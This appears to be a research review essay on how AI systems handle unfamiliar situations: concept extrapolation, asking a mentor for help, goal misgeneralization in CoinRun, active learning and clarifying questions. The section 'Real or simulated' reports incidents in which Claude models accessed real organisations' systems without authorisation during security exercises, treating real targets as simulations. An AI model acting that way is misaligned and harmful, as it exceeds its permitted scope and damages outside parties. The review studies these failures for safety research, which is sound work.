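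A person who is asked may not already have an answer. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that an old concept can have one successor or several. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two: the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the way heat feels to a person. Someone choosing between them is partly deciding what the word will mean.

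*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people revise their concepts in strange situations partly according to their values, so a system can't learn how to extend those concepts from neutral factual questions alone. For example, suppose a procedure could turn an object into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. For a diamond, this change is a nuisance variable, because nearly everyone would find the mirror image as good as the original. A mirror-image dog might look perfectly healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food.

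The dog would starve, and a system that understood enough biology could predict that fact. The only value it would need is that the dog should live, which is hardly controversial. The argument is stronger for concepts such as death, where people who agree on all the biology can still disagree about when a patient on a ventilator has died.

### Asking for help in theory

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help can work even when some mistakes are irreversible. Their agent starts with no knowledge and can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. It asks whenever that situation is farther than a threshold ε from every relevant situation the mentor has already handled. In the long run, the agent does almost as well as the mentor on average, and the share of steps on which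 it asks falls towards zero.

The proof assumes what they call local generalisation. If μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and π(s) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The assumption is that reusing advice from a similar situation adds little risk, and that the upper limit on this added risk grows with the distance between the two situations. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general, even with a mentor.

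The measure of distance must reflect what is dangerous. Suppose a system describes a burrito by the weight of each ingredient in grams. An extra 100 grams of rice moves the burrito's description a distance of 100, while a fatal 0.0001 grams of toxin moves it only 0.0001. If that toxin raises the risk of death from almost 0 to almost 1, L has to be about 10,000. The theorem's limit on harm is proportional to L, so it would be practically useless here.

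Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case: a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they say, a good encoding would treat the two as dissimilar. Their agent needs only a way to find the distance to the nearest familiar case, not the encoding itself, but whoever supplies that distance has already decided which differences matter.

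Counting more attributes also makes the guarantee weaker. With T steps and n attributes, the limit on the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring other factors, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions for one attribute and about 530,000 for ten.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can only abstain. The paper too measures unfamiliarity by distance, here from a point that represents fully familiar inputs.

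### Do agents ask at the right moment?

In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the far right in training, so "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines such levels generally as those where every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal (here, "go right") is also optimal for the true goal, so training on them never discourages the substitute.

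In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert program for help when it was uncertain. This worked better than never asking, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked much better than relying on the agent's uncertainty.

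To find out why, the researchers trained two helper programs in the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that received the raw picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features, and it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It seemed to ask near ledges instead. The researchers suspect that the agent's features didn't represent the coin. Reaching the right-hand side had always been enough during training, so the agent didn't need to detect the coin.

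This held beyond a single game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments that included games and simulated robot arms. No method performed best in more than three environments, and handing over control at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Helper programs trained in the test conditions did better in 15 of the 19 environments when their input included the raw observations.

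The same problem affects active learning, in which a program chooses which pictures a person should label, usually the ones it is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails when a classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. The classifier is confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so the program doesn't select that picture for labelling.

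One remedy uses records of where each picture came from, such as the region or the camera. The program averages its uncertainty over each source's pictures and asks about the sources with the highest average. This improved accuracy on the group of pictures the classifier handled worst. But the records must be related to the change. If birds in Iceland don't appear against their usual backgrounds and the records give only the camera, the averages may not reveal the change.

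Language models can ask clarifying questions, but they differ greatly in how often they do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks that lacked necessary information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. All three models now have successors, and training can change how often a model asks. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear.

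The instructions in these tests are incomplete from the start. But "Make a burrito" looks complete, and its ambiguity becomes apparent only when the system finds a cheap ingredient that nobody had in mind.

### Real or simulated

A system may also notice a difference and carry on anyway. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

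The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning generally described its surroundings as a simulation. Investigators later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of them that way.

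The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the target was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

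Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Another reading, which goes beyond Anthropic's, is that whether the target was real had little influence on the model's choice of action, though it would be decisive for people. On this reading, it was almost a nuisance variable, because the task called for the same next step either way. The model's reasoning did note in five places that a step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated, but never while it was considering a harmful act. The effect of the outright message also shows that the difference had some influence.

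An internal research model stopped once it concluded its target was real, but it carried on in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. In a simulation of its own case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

Copies of the model could already recognise the evidence, so on this reading the failure lay in how much the evidence affected what the model did, and a better novelty detector would not have been enough.

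### Do large models already know what matters?

An optimist can reply that nobody needs to write the list of nuisances by hand any more. Large language models have learned from so much human writing that any current one can explain that a toxin in a burrito matters and the colour of the plate usually doesn't. A system built on such a model could use the model to decide which differences to ask about.

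This is a good answer to the burrito problem as Yudkowsky posed it, and some evidence from psychology supports it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from the language model LLaMA3-70B predicted people's similarity judgements and matched human categories better than older word representations did, although they diverged from people on some visual properties. However, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between models' and people's judgements of which members of a category are typical. In that paper's own test of Italian categories, models were less likely to identify the typical member when people had named many examples.

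Researchers can repeat such comparisons on newer models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) has made classic human ratings available in digital form, including one set of 552 items in ten categories. But typicality is only a rough guide to what matters. For example, people rate squash as an untypical fruit, although it is safe to eat.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) provides a more direct test by measuring what models do. It gave 16 models 205 simple requests with unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy, which the models could discover by exploring the simulated setting. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. This counts against the optimistic view, but newer models may do better, and a model can fail because it explored too little rather than because it misjudged what mattered.

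To tell these explanations apart, researchers could first ask a varied group of people how much each of several changes to a task matters. They could then give a system the task many times, making one change each time and checking that the system has seen it. If the optimist is right, the system should carry on when the plate is a new colour and stop when the sauce contains an undeclared allergen, and it should do so as reliably in the middle of a long task as when someone asks for its opinion. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident tested a single difference in this way, and that model did badly.

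The test should also include changes that people disagree about. If a customer orders a vegetarian burrito and the beans contain a little lard, some vegetarians would refuse it and others wouldn't mind. A system that had learned the average opinion might serve the burrito anyway, when it should have asked the customer first.
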